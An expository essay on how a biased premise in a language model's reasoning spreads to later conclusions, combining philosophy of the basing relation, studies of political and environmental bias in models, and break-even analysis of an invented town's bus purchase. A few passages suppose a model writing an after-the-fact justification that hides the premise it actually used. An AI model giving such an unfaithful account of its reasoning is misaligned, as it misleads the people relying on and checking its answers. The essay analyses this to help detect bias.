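# Tracing how a biased premise affects later conclusions in a model's reasoning

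## Documented biases and the conclusions outside their home domain

Researchers have found that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lean in predictable directions on particular sets of questions, such as which country was in the right in a border clash or whether somebody will keep up an exercise routine. Each finding comes from one set of questions, and it is not obvious which other conclusions the bias can distort, since an answer about a town's budget may draw on a judgment about the climate. Tracing means finding out which conclusions rest on a given premise. A premise here is a claim, value judgment or estimate from which the model draws further claims.

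### How a model acquires its tendencies

Developers train a model in two broad stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. This produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model with examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and with rewards and penalties for the answers it produces. The rewards often follow the preferences of human raters.

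A bias can enter during pre-training or post-training, and researchers disagree about which matters more. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and post-trained versions of seven models by asking which of two countries had behaved more justifiably in an invented incident. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After post-training, Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. On party politics, however, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a strong correlation between the stances in the training data and those of the models, which was already present in most base models. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) is consistent with both results. In the open model Olmo 3, a "deep" component of bias hardly changed after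 pre-training, while a "shallow" component grew with every later stage. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have preferences that their multiple-choice questions failed to bring out.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful training experiment on how far a bias spreads. The researchers trained three models on answers to opinion surveys and varied the share of answers typical of one group rather than another, such as Democrats rather than Republicans, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The models' answers became more lopsided than the training data. The models also leaned the same way, though less strongly, on survey questions that the training data did not cover.

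Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and sits dry until somebody drowns it. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model worked through the riddle line by line, rejected a pencil and a candle because height and drowning have little to do with how people use them, and settled on a coffee bean. A reader can follow the steps the model wrote down, though these may not be all the steps it took. When Liu and colleagues had the models in the survey experiment reason first, the lean persisted but stayed roughly in proportion to the training data instead of exceeding it.

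### What a documented bias is evidence of

A documented bias is a tendency to err in a known direction that researchers have measured across a group of models. Its home domain is the set of questions on which they measured it.

Calling a model's answer an error requires a standard, and that standard is often debatable. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models a German survey of environmental attitudes. Nineteen scored higher than the average German respondent on the measures of both emotional concern for the environment and how seriously respondents take environmental problems. The difference is well measured, but it is an error only if the average German is right, which we can't determine from a survey.

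Four of the 31 models scored below the German average on both scales, so the finding about the group does not hold for every model. In *OptimismBench* (2026), a test of optimism and pessimism in models' forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini leaned 19.9 points towards optimism on questions about health habits, while Anthropic's Sonnet leaned 10.2 points towards pessimism. Someone who had heard only that models are optimistic would correct Sonnet's forecasts in the wrong direction.

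In *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), the philosopher Katia Vavova describes a case that helps show how much such a finding should worry a person who has one answer from one model. She imagines a subject who watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to tell her that, for half the subjects, the video contained hidden cues that primed them towards one reading of the data, and that every primed subject came to believe it. They cannot tell her which half she was in. Vavova argues that the subject has to become less confident, and that she may not reassure herself by looking at the data again and finding it as convincing as before. The letter makes error probable, whereas a friend's remark that we might all be brains in vats only raises a possibility of error that was there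 all along.

The user of a model is in much the same position as the subject. A documented bias is a stronger reason to doubt an answer than the general fact that any model can be wrong. It does not prove that the answer is wrong, since this model may be one of the exceptions and a biased reasoner is sometimes right anyway. The two cases differ in that the experimenters knew that exactly half their subjects were primed, whereas an average bias across 31 models does not give the probability that the bias affected a particular answer.

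A bias can lie in a value judgment or in an estimate. A value judgment is a premise about what matters or how much it matters, such as how much weight future people deserve. An estimate is a premise that gives a quantity or a probability, such as the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. In practice the two mix. For example, the German Environment Agency estimates the climate damage from one tonne emitted in 2024 at 300 euros, but this figure assumes a time preference rate of 1 percent, which means that harm counts for slightly less each year further into the future. A person who thinks that later people count in full would arrive at a higher number.

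A bias in one kind of premise also doesn't imply a bias in the other. Kunkel and colleagues asked their models for the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide, and most gave a figure between 50 and 200 euros, well under the agency's. The researchers warn against reading much into these prices, because some of the models' valuations jumped by orders of magnitude when a question asked for trillions instead of billions. Still, anyone who inferred an inflated carbon price from the models' green attitudes would have been wrong.

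### An invented example: the town's buses

A town asks a model whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. Suppose that the model overrates the harm of carbon emissions, and that researchers have documented this bias in models of its kind. The bias is as invented as the town, and the prices in the German study point, if anything, the other way. Suppose also that the model's reasoning is fully known. It arrives at three conclusions:

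- "Buy the buses." The model put a price on the carbon that the town would no longer emit and counted the result among the benefits.
- "The battery covers the 220 km route." The model worked this out from the size of the battery and the energy that a bus uses per kilometre.
- "Postpone the new library, since the bus money is committed." The model took the purchase as settled and looked at what remained in the budget.

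A conclusion is exposed to a bias if a series of inferences, called a dependency path, leads to it from a premise in the bias's home domain. "Buy the buses" is exposed because it relies on a carbon price. The claim about the battery is not exposed, although it concerns the same buses and appears in the same answer. The advice about the library is exposed, although it has nothing to do with the climate, because the carbon price supports buying the buses and that purchase uses up the money.

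Whether a claim is exposed depends on how the model reached it, so the topic alone is not enough to tell. If the model had first decided in favour of the buses and then picked a flattering figure for energy use, the battery claim would be exposed too. The example assumes this did not happen, but with a real model somebody would have to check.

An exposed conclusion is contaminated if the bias has changed it. Many exposed conclusions may be unaffected. For example, the fuel savings might justify the buses at any sensible carbon price, so a model without the bias would give the same advice.

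### Three answers about reach

Someone who learns of the carbon bias could distrust the model's answers on the same subject, any answer that relies on a judgment from the bias's home domain, or everything the model concludes.

Assuming that a bias affects only the subject in which it was measured is the modest choice, since it goes little beyond the evidence and measurements of this sort generalise poorly. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to compare candidates, and they came out left of centre, as models had in most earlier studies. Barmettler then put 48 real Swiss referenda to leading models. The eight that answered often enough to analyse agreed most with the parties of the centre, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted, although a test with only eight models could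 easily miss a moderate relationship. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) similarly reports that telling models to play a political role affected their work on other tasks, but that the effect varied by task and dataset.

The Swiss result is a problem for the same-subject answer, though. The questionnaire and the referenda are both about Swiss politics, so if a lean on one doesn't show up on the other, "the same subject" is too wide. In the town's case, it is too wide because it gives us no good reason to suspect the battery claim, and also too narrow because it leads us to treat the library as unaffected.

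There is a respectable argument for distrusting everything a biased model concludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Higher-Order Evidence* opens with a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the reasoner feeling clear-headed. She would have the same reason to doubt anything else she worked out at that altitude. The entry lists bias among the sources of this kind of evidence, so perhaps a model's bias is likewise a reason to doubt all its conclusions.

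Some experiments appear to support the idea that a bias in one domain affects conclusions in others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers and, in a separate run, with left-leaning answers. The models then shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and to some extent on holiday plans and food. In *OptimismBench*, the subject of a question accounted for only 1.4 percent of the variation in bias, which suggests that optimism depends mostly on the model and only slightly on the topic.

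Unlike the pilot's hypoxia, which makes any conclusion suspect, the carbon bias pushes in only one direction. If a model that overrates the harm of emissions still advised the town to keep its diesel buses, the bias would be no reason to doubt that advice and would, if anything, be a reason to trust it. A closer parallel, from the same encyclopedia entry, is a wall under a red lamp. Learning about the lamp undermines the belief that the wall is red, but not the belief that it is not red. The experiments do not support doubting every conclusion either. When Graham and colleagues asked their models neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, the answers barely changed. Total distrust is also hard to act on. Vavova points out that evidence counts as evidence only against background beliefs that one takes for granted, so a reasoner who sets them all aside cannot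 judge whether the doubt was justified.

The remaining answer, which follows the reasoning, is that a conclusion on any subject is exposed if it rests on a value judgment or estimate from the home domain. This answer classifies all three of the town's conclusions correctly. It also helps explain the Swiss result, because a vote on a particular bill can rest on costs and trade-offs that play no part in agreeing with a general principle. Barmettler favours a similar explanation. With this answer, the town's officials can see that they need to check the carbon price and how the model used it.

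This answer requires somebody to find the dependency paths, and some bias may spread without following any. It is hard to see what inference leads from a view on taxes to a taste in food. Graham and colleagues think that the model picks up a political identity from the economics answers and then applies it everywhere. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reports that training a model to support certain sports teams changed its political answers, in no clear liberal or conservative direction. If training shifts two sets of answers at once like this, the second set has a bias of its own, and tracing what depends on the first set will not reveal it. It is unclear how much of the spread in ordinary models happens this way. When the models of Liu and colleagues gave slanted answers to questions outside their training data, the cause could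 have been a shared premise or a shared identity, since both would produce the same final answers.

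## What it means for a conclusion to rest on a premise

The carbon bias can affect the advice about the town's library because that advice rests on the bus purchase, which rests on a carbon price. But "rests on" can mean at least three things, and which conclusions are suspect depends on which one is meant. The carbon price may support the advice to buy the buses, meaning that the price, if correct, is a good reason to buy them. The price may have caused the model to give that advice. Or the price may be necessary to the advice, meaning that the model would drop the advice without it.

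Usually all three hold at once, but some can hold without the others. In *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, the philosophers Bondy and Carter describe Sam, who has seen a reliable forecast giving a 95 percent chance of rain. She doesn't trust forecasts, but she believes it will rain because she woke up feeling sure. The forecast supports her belief but didn't cause it, and she would still expect rain if the forecaster withdrew it. In another version, Sam expects rain today because her horoscope predicted rain this week and none has fallen yet. Here the horoscope causes her belief, and she might well give up that belief if somebody talked her out of astrology, but the horoscope is not evidence of rain.

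If the forecaster turned out to be biased towards rain, that would give us no reason to think the first Sam's belief had gone wrong because of it. So someone tracing a bias is looking for more than support.

### Causal, counterfactual and doxastic accounts

Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. It matters to them mainly because it bears on justification. Someone who has good evidence but believes on a hunch seems no better justified than someone who has only the hunch. Philosophers have not agreed on how to analyze the relation.

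Most accounts are causal. According to the survey article *Epistemic Reasons II*, the most popular version requires the reason to be a sustaining cause, meaning that it keeps the belief in place now. Having started the belief is not enough, because people can lose old reasons and acquire new ones. An official who came to favour the electric buses because of the carbon price, but now favours them only for the fuel savings, no longer bases that view on the carbon price.

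The standard difficulty is that one belief can help cause another without being a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* gives an example from Alvin Plantinga, who imagines suddenly seeing Sylvia, getting rattled, dropping his tea and scalding his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his evidence for it. John Turri responds by requiring that the causing manifest a cognitive trait, such as the habit of taking experience at face value or of reasoning in a certain pattern. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes, and defines a cause as something that would change the belief if we intervened on it.

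McCain's repair has an awkward result for chains of reasoning. If Sally infers *q* from *p* and then *t* from *q*, her belief in *t* is not based on *p*, because *p* is not a direct cause of it. McCain replies that the belief still depends on *p*. That dependence matters for tracing a bias, because an error in the carbon price can affect the library advice even though the advice is one inference removed from the price. "Rests on" therefore has to include premises further up the chain.

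In the simplest counterfactual account, a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief when they lose the reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) calls this the dispositional account.

Marshall Swain's more elaborate version responds to an example by Keith Lehrer. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders, and the evidence suggests that he committed them all. A tarot reading convinces the lawyer that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that does show this. He recognizes that the reasoning is good, but emotions about the case are so strong that it could never have convinced him by itself, and only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer thought that the lawyer could still know, because of the reasoning, that his client is innocent. To allow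 for this, Swain counted a reason as a basis for a belief if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been missing and the belief and nearly everything else stayed the same.

Swain's account can get the direction of dependence wrong. In Joseph Tolliver's counterexample, a physics student measures the length of a pendulum and uses it to calculate the period, so her belief about the period is based on her belief about the length. If she had not measured the length but still held both beliefs, her belief about the period would support her belief about the length. Swain's account therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length was based on her belief about the period all along. This mistake matters when tracing an error, because the aim is to find which belief the error started in and which it spread to.

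On doxastic accounts, whether a belief is based on a reason depends instead on what the reasoner believes about the reason. In the strongest version, it is enough that the person thinks the reason is a good one for the belief. This fits the lawyer's case but has odd consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on basing describes an imaginary cult member, Ezekiel, whose leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, as he accepts whatever the leader says, but surely his belief that he had eggs for breakfast is not now based on his belief in God.

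People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an example from *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997), Wiley has read and watched so much about roadrunners that he has many mental images of them. He sees a blur cross a desert road and concludes, correctly, that it was a roadrunner. Asked how he knows, he says he saw the bird clearly, but he didn't. His belief is based on the blur and on what he had learned about the local wildlife, although he would never mention either. Korcz adopts a disjunctive view, on which either a suitable cause or a suitable belief about the reason can be enough for a belief to be based on that reason. He admits that someone still has to show that this view isn't ad hoc.

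### A belief held for two sufficient reasons

Suppose the model recommends the electric buses because of both the carbon price and the fuel savings, and either alone would have been enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry compares such a belief to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The table would stay up with only the middle leg or only the other four.

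Both reasons support and sustain the advice, so on a causal account the advice is based on both. The same is true on a doxastic account if the reasoner regards both as good reasons. The dispositional account fails here because if the model lost either the carbon price or the fuel savings, it would keep the advice because of the other. The advice would then be based on neither, which can't be right for a belief with two good reasons behind it. McCain's definition avoids this problem because it depends on what each reason would do if the other were absent.

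The failed test is still useful because its result is close to what the town wants to know. If the model would have dropped its advice without the carbon price, the price made the difference. If the model would have kept its advice, the advice is exposed to the carbon bias but not contaminated by it. The fuel savings are independent support, a reason for the conclusion that does not depend on the biased premise.

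### A justification invented afterwards

People sometimes believe something for one reason and later credit the belief to another. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, examine an extreme case invented by Jonathan Schaffer, in which a demon makes a person believe something on a bad basis, such as a guess, and then makes it seem to the person that good evidence was the reason. They argue that no current account of basing allows this. If taking a reason to be good is sufficient for basing, the belief is based on the good evidence as soon as the person thinks so. If taking a reason to be good is necessary, the belief stops being based on the guess. Swain's account also makes the good evidence a basis, because that evidence would have caused the belief if the guess had not. On causal accounts, they say, the demon's interference is a deviant cause,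 like the spilled tea, so it does not make the guess a basis.

The argument about causal accounts depends on the demon's tampering. Suppose a model that nobody has tampered with chooses the electric buses because of its carbon price, then writes a justification that mentions only fuel savings. On a causal account, its advice rests on the carbon price, whatever the justification contains. The dispositional account agrees, because the model would keep its advice without the fuel savings but drop it without the carbon price. On the strong doxastic account, the advice would now rest on the fuel savings, if the model can be said to take them as its reason at all.

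The philosopher Adam Leite goes further than the doxastic accounts and holds that a person's sincere declaration of a reason settles what the belief is based on. He compares giving one's reasons to delivering checkmate rather than to reporting that one has won. Bondy and Carter have some sympathy with this view because a person who says "these are my reasons" accepts responsibility for them and invites criticism if they are poor. It is sensible to want that from a colleague, but the view would not work as a rule for tracing bias, because a model could make its conclusion no longer count as based on a biased premise by writing a new justification.

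For this purpose, a conclusion rests on a premise when the reasoner holds the conclusion at least partly because of that premise, where "because" is causal. This definition doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs about its own reasons, or on whether the superstitious lawyer is justified. Bondy and Carter argue that he is, using a cleaner case in which scientists have made the evidence causally inert for a lawyer who still correctly sees that it proves her client innocent. Other philosophers find Lehrer's original judgment about the superstitious lawyer unconvincing. But if somebody discovered that his tarot deck was stacked in favour of innocence, his conclusion would need checking, however good the reasoning he found later.

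### The premises of a step in written reasoning

With a model, the obvious place to look for premises is its written reasoning. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give a formal definition for solutions to mathematical problems. A solution is a series of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₜ. The premises of a step sᵢ are a set Pᵢ of earlier steps that meets two conditions:

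- Verifiability: a checker can verify sᵢ from Pᵢ alone, written F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1.
- Minimality: if the checker loses any one member of Pᵢ, it can no longer verify sᵢ, written F(sᵢ | Pᵢ \ {sⱼ}) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ.

F is a function that estimates whether a step can be verified from the steps supplied. Pᵢ is enough to verify the step and contains nothing superfluous, but another such set may have fewer members. If a step follows from step 4 alone, and also from steps 1 and 2 together, both sets qualify.

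The definition captures whether steps support a conclusion, which a reader can check from the text. The same steps qualify as premises whether they led the model to its answer or the model had the answer first and wrote them to fit, so a justification invented afterwards can still have a good set of premises. This matters less for finding mistakes in solutions, which was the goal of Mukherjee and colleagues, because a flawed proof is flawed however it was produced.

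The definition also has a problem when a conclusion has two reasons that are each sufficient. Suppose the model writes that the fuel savings exceed the extra cost of the buses, then that the avoided carbon is also worth more than the extra cost, and then that the town should buy them. Either of the first two steps is enough to verify the advice, so the two together do not count as its premises, because either could be removed. The definition gives no way to choose between them, and someone who chose the fuel savings would record that the advice does not depend on the carbon price. This may seldom happen in school maths problems, which usually have one set of inputs, but advice often has several reasons that would each be enough.

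### The argument for reach by dependency

The claim that a bias reaches other subjects through dependency can now be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. A documented bias gives a reason to expect error inside its home domain.
2. That reason carries over to any conclusion that rests on a judgment from the home domain.
3. It does not carry over to any other conclusion.

If all three are true, the conclusions outside the home domain that the bias gives us reason to doubt are exactly the exposed ones.

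Premise (1) follows from the definition of a documented bias, provided that the tendency researchers measured also appears when a model uses the judgment partway through another task. The idea behind (2) is familiar from arithmetic, where a pupil can correctly double a wrong subtotal. Mukherjee and colleagues use the term accumulation error for a step like this, which is valid in itself but has at least one incorrect premise. How much doubt carries over to the conclusion depends on what else supports it, and calling a step an accumulation error does not mean that the final answer is wrong.

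Premise (3) separates this position from general distrust. The argument for it is that a reason to doubt one judgment is normally a reason to doubt only the conclusions that rest on it, so the battery claim calls for only the ordinary caution we would apply to any model's arithmetic.

### How a bias can spread without a premise

Premise (3) is also the weakest of the three, because a bias can affect a conclusion that does not rest on any judgment in the bias's home domain.

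A single cause can distort two beliefs separately, so that neither rests on the other. Bondy and Carter mention in passing that a hypnotist might make Sam believe it will rain, as a treatment for her fear of sunlight. A careless hypnotist could also leave her with a second false belief in the same session, such as that umbrellas are cheap this week, and she would not have inferred either belief from the other. Training can do something similar to a model. Graham and colleagues' models may be an example, since their answers on food shifted after fine-tuning on economics.

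If models that overrate the harm of emissions also tend to overrate the range of electric vehicles, then learning that a model has the carbon bias is some reason to doubt its 220 km figure, even though it never used a carbon price to get it. The strength of that reason depends on how often the two biases occur together, which someone would have to measure. A defender of (3) can reply that the second belief then has its own bias. That is correct about the causes, but (3) is a claim about evidence.

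Broadening "rests on" to cover every causal influence of one belief on another would save (3), but it would make the dependencies untraceable. *Epistemic Reasons II* borrows a case from Turri that shows why. Because of a malfunction in his brain, Wilt's belief that the lettuce has wilted sustains his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games this season. On the broader reading, the football prediction rests on his belief about the lettuce, but nobody going through Wilt's reasons for the prediction would think to check whether the lettuce had wilted.

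A bias can also influence the search for evidence. The superstitious lawyer went back to the files because of a tarot reading. If the cards had indicated guilt, he might never have found the proof of innocence, although the cards appear in no step of that proof. Similarly, a model that overrates the harm of emissions might look for cities where electric buses have done well. It finds accurate reports of good winter range and concludes from them that the town's buses will manage in January. The premises of that conclusion are all true, and the judgment about emissions is not one of them. The judgment helped lead the model to the conclusion but doesn't support it, so if the model now gave the judgment up, the reports would support the conclusion just as well as before.

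The defender has a better answer here, which is that a decision to look for successful cities is itself a conclusion. If the model made that decision because of the carbon judgment, a dependency path leads from the judgment at least as far as the search, and someone with a record of the searches could find that path. But no list of premises would include the report from a city where the batteries failed, because the model never read it.

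Finally, a bias can change how a reasoner weighs evidence that everybody has. Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* uses the example of two people who disagree about whether capital punishment deters murder. Psychologists have found that people's beliefs can move further apart even when they receive the same evidence, and the usual explanation is that each person's existing view of the question affects how they process the evidence. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* uses a Bayesian model, a model of belief based on the rules of probability, to show that this can happen even without that effect, when the two people differ at the start only in how reliable they think their sources are.

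How much a reader trusts each source can change the conclusion. Two readers each start out thinking it 50 percent likely that electric buses break down more often than diesel ones. A fleet operator reports that they do, and a manufacturer reports that they don't. The first reader thinks the operator is right 80 percent of the time and the manufacturer 60 percent. Treating the reports as independent, this reader multiplies even odds by 0.8/0.2 for the operator and by 0.4/0.6 for the manufacturer, and arrives at odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent. The second reader thinks the operator is right 60 percent of the time and the manufacturer 80 percent, and arrives at 27 percent.

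In this example the weighing reduces to premises, because "the operator is right 80 percent of the time" is an estimate like any other. If a model trusts the manufacturer more because the manufacturer shares its view of emissions, there is a dependency path from the carbon bias to the claim about breakdowns, and (3) still holds. A defender of (3) might hope to find a hidden premise in every case of weighing.

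A puzzle by Lewis Carroll suggests that this cannot always work. As Bondy and Carter retell it, a student accepts *P*, and accepts that *P* entails *Q*, but does not see that *Q* follows. The teacher adds the premise that if *P* is true and *P* entails *Q*, then *Q* is true. The student accepts that too, but still does not see that *Q* follows. However many premises the teacher adds, the student still has to make the inference, and knowing how to do so is not another premise. Weighing evidence seems to be similar. A reasoner given the explicit premise that both reports deserve equal weight might accept it and still read one more charitably than the other.

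The word "only" therefore has to come out of the thesis, because a conclusion with no dependency path from the home domain can still be distorted. These objections don't count against the claim that a conclusion is exposed if it rests on a judgment from the home domain. But (3) has to be narrowed to roughly the claim that, without separate evidence of a shared cause, a slanted search or slanted weighing, a documented bias gives no particular reason to doubt a conclusion that does not rest on the bias's home domain.

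The town therefore can't assume the battery claim is free of the bias just because the model didn't use a carbon price to reach it. The bias could have affected the claim in other ways, and each needs its own test. To find a shared distortion, the officials could ask the model for the range of buses whose real range they already know. To detect a slanted search, they would need a list of what the model looked up and someone to run the opposite searches. To check how the model weighed the evidence, they could swap the names on the operator's and the manufacturer's reports and see whether the answer changes, though this would only catch a slant that depends on who wrote the reports.

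## When a biased premise changes the conclusion, and by how much

A speaker counts the people at a talk, gets 53, and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. The correct count is 52, but the speaker double-counted someone who changed seats. The philosopher Ted Warfield published this case, known as Handout, in 2005. The speaker's conclusion rests on a false premise, but it would be strange to deny that the speaker knows there are enough handouts.

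The same could be true of the town's bus advice. The carbon bias can affect it, but the advice may still be right even if the carbon price is wrong. That depends on whether the error in the price is large enough to reverse the advice. The town can often calculate how large the error would have to be, even if it never learns the actual error.

### The miscounted audience

Handout is a possible counterexample to counter-closure, the principle that knowledge gained by inference needs known premises. Ball and Blome-Tillmann defend a version of it in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, on which if a person knows *q*, and believes *q* only because of a competent deduction from premises that include *p*, then that person knows *p*. The speaker's count is false, so the speaker can't know it. If the speaker still knows that the copies will suffice, and believes it only because of the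 count, the principle is false.

Philosophers are reluctant to give it up because it explains why some lucky beliefs aren't knowledge. In a well-known case, Smith believes that his colleague Nogot owns a Ford and infers that somebody in the office owns one. Nogot has been pretending, but another colleague, Havit, does own a Ford. Smith's conclusion is therefore true, but he doesn't know it, and the obvious explanation is that he inferred it from a falsehood. Anyone who thinks that the speaker gained knowledge from a falsehood needs another explanation of why Smith didn't.

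Ball and Blome-Tillmann argue that the conclusion in Handout doesn't depend on the false premise. On their account, the count gives the speaker two beliefs, an explicit one that there are exactly 53 people and an unspoken one that there are about 53. The second is true, and the conclusion about the handouts rests on it. To support this, they imagine that someone who has counted the room fifteen times, and got 52 each time, tells the speaker that the number is certainly not 53. The speaker would not start to worry about the handouts, so the conclusion can't have depended on the belief that there were exactly 53 people.

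Not everyone accepts this defence. Baggio argues in *Knowledge from Falsehoods Reconsidered* that counter-closure is untenable, though for different reasons from those of earlier critics. Federico Luzzi objects to the appeal to an unspoken belief. It would be odd if the speaker reasoned from the exact figure when the count was right, but from the approximate one when somebody had changed seats unnoticed, since the two cases would seem the same to the speaker. A defender can reply that the speaker relies on the approximate figure in both cases, though it is hard to see how anyone would check this.

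Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, avoid the unspoken belief about the room. They reconstruct the inference from two premises about the counting itself:

1. The result of my count is 53.
2. The margin of error of my counting, in a room like this, is about plus or minus five.

The conclusion that there are fewer than 100 people follows from two premises, both of which are true even though the count is wrong. If the speaker also naively believes that there are exactly 53 people, Hofmann and Kohl regard that belief as irrelevant, as long as the speaker believes both premises and relies on them.

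The second premise is essential, as Montminy (2014) illustrates in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* with another of Warfield's cases. Ted has a meeting at 7 pm. His watch reads 2:58, so he concludes that he isn't late, but the time is really 2:56. Montminy supposes that Ted has just woken indoors from a nap of unknown length, so his only evidence about the time is his watch, which sets itself by radio signals from an atomic clock. If Ted has good reason to think that the watch is nearly right whenever it isn't exactly right, he would still be justified in believing that it is about three o'clock after learning that it is not 2:58. If he has no idea what the watch does when the signal fails, he would no longer have that justification. Montminy concludes that in this second version Ted never knew he was on time, although his watch was only two minutes off. The reasoner needs some grounds for expecting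 the error to be small, even when it is small.

The two sides disagree about the basis of the speaker's knowledge, but they agree that the conclusion in Handout is good. Any count the speaker was at all likely to reach, from 48 to 58 on Hofmann and Kohl's figures, would have led to the same conclusion. An exposed conclusion can therefore be sound if it stays the same across the likely range of error in its premise.

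Whether an error in a premise makes the conclusion false depends on more than the size of the error. In an example by Risto Hilpinen, a mother reads her son's temperature as 40 degrees Celsius when it is 39.2, and correctly concludes that he has a fever, which Hilpinen defines as a temperature above 37. If the thermometer had read 37.7 when the boy's temperature was 36.9, the error would still have been 0.8 degrees, but her conclusion would have been false.

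Hofmann and Kohl's account suits documented biases well, because a documented bias is information about a method. Suppose a town official knows that the model prices carbon at $200 a tonne, and has good evidence that models of this kind overstate the price by up to $40. The official can conclude that the right price is at least $160 without believing that it is $200. The range lies below the model's figure because the direction of the bias is known, whereas the speaker's margin extended both ways. The $40 is hard to estimate, and the official should allow for a wider range than an average across many models suggests.

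### Sensitivity and the break-even test

When a conclusion is a number, a simple formula gives the approximate effect of a bias:

change in conclusion ≈ sensitivity × bias in premise

The sensitivity is how much the conclusion changes per unit change in the premise, which is the derivative of the conclusion with respect to the premise. The formula is called first-order because it leaves out the curvature of the relationship.

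Suppose the electric buses cost the town $12 million more than diesel ones, save $8 million in operating costs and avoid 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The model uses a carbon price of $200 a tonne, which makes the avoided emissions worth $8 million and the net benefit $4 million. Each extra dollar on the carbon price adds $40,000 to the net benefit, so the sensitivity is 40,000. If the right price is $160, the model's price is $40 too high and it overstates the net benefit by 40,000 × $40, or $1.6 million.

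| Carbon price per tonne | Value of avoided carbon | Net benefit | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 (the model's price) | $8.0 million | +$4.0 million | Buy |
| $160 | $6.4 million | +$2.4 million | Buy |
| $100 | $4.0 million | 0 | Either |
| $80 | $3.2 million | −$0.8 million | Keep diesel |

At $160 the bias has contaminated the figure of $4 million but not the advice. At $80 it has contaminated both.

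The advice changes at the break-even carbon price, which is $100 per tonne. At that price the net benefit is zero, because the 40,000 tonnes of avoided carbon are worth $4 million, the amount that the operating savings don't cover. The town therefore only needs to decide whether the right price is above or below $100, which is easier than finding the exact price, though not always easy. The break-even price falls inside the range that most models gave in the German study of environmental attitudes.

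HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to assessing spending proposals, calls the break-even figure a switching value and tells officials to calculate it for at least their preferred option. For benefits that cannot be priced with confidence, it recommends that officials work out how much the benefit would have to be worth for the proposal to break even, then explain whether that is likely. The test therefore works for value judgments as well as estimates. For example, two councillors who disagree about how much future people matter may still agree that a tonne of carbon does more than $100 of harm.

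The test also shows which premise to check first. Willow, an imaginary proposal in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), needs an initial investment of £2 million and has a net benefit of about £582,000. The switching value of the investment is £2.582 million, so a 29 percent overrun would wipe out the benefit. Willow is much less sensitive to equipment costs. If they rose by 40 percent in every year, the net benefit would still be £432,000, and at that rate they would have to rise by about 155 percent before Willow stopped being worthwhile. The investment is therefore the figure to check first.

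A break-even value is more informative alongside a measurement of the bias. The Treasury has measured what it calls optimism bias, the documented tendency of officials as a group to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. *The Green Book* requires officials to correct for it from the start, preferably by the average gap between past forecasts and what later happened. In a worked example, the Treasury adds 66 percent, the upper end of its generic adjustment, to the £100 million forecast cost of an unusual civil engineering project. If costs like Willow's were prone to overruns of that size, its investment would come to £3.32 million, far beyond the switching value.

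The correction gets smaller as officials learn more about the project. In the same example, they find a risk that would have cost £30 million, spend £10 million on preventing it, and reduce the adjustment from £66 million to £36 million. A correction for a model's bias could work the same way, starting from what researchers have found about models in general and shrinking as somebody checks the particular answer. The Treasury can compare its forecasts with the final bills, and a town could compare an estimate of a bus's energy use with the energy the bus actually uses. But there is no later outcome to compare with a judgment about how much future people matter.

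An error's effect on later steps in a dependency path depends on what each step passes on. If every step passes on a number, the sensitivities multiply. Suppose the model divides the net benefit among the town's 20,000 households and calculates that each is $200 better off. Each extra dollar on the carbon price adds $40,000 to the net benefit, or $2 per household, so a price $40 too high overstates each household's gain by $80.

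The advice to postpone the library depends only on whether the town buys the buses, and it would be the same at any carbon price above $100. A price $40 too high therefore has no effect on the advice, while a price $120 too high reverses it. An error does not necessarily shrink with distance from the premise, because a yes-or-no step can block a small bias completely and let a larger one through in full.

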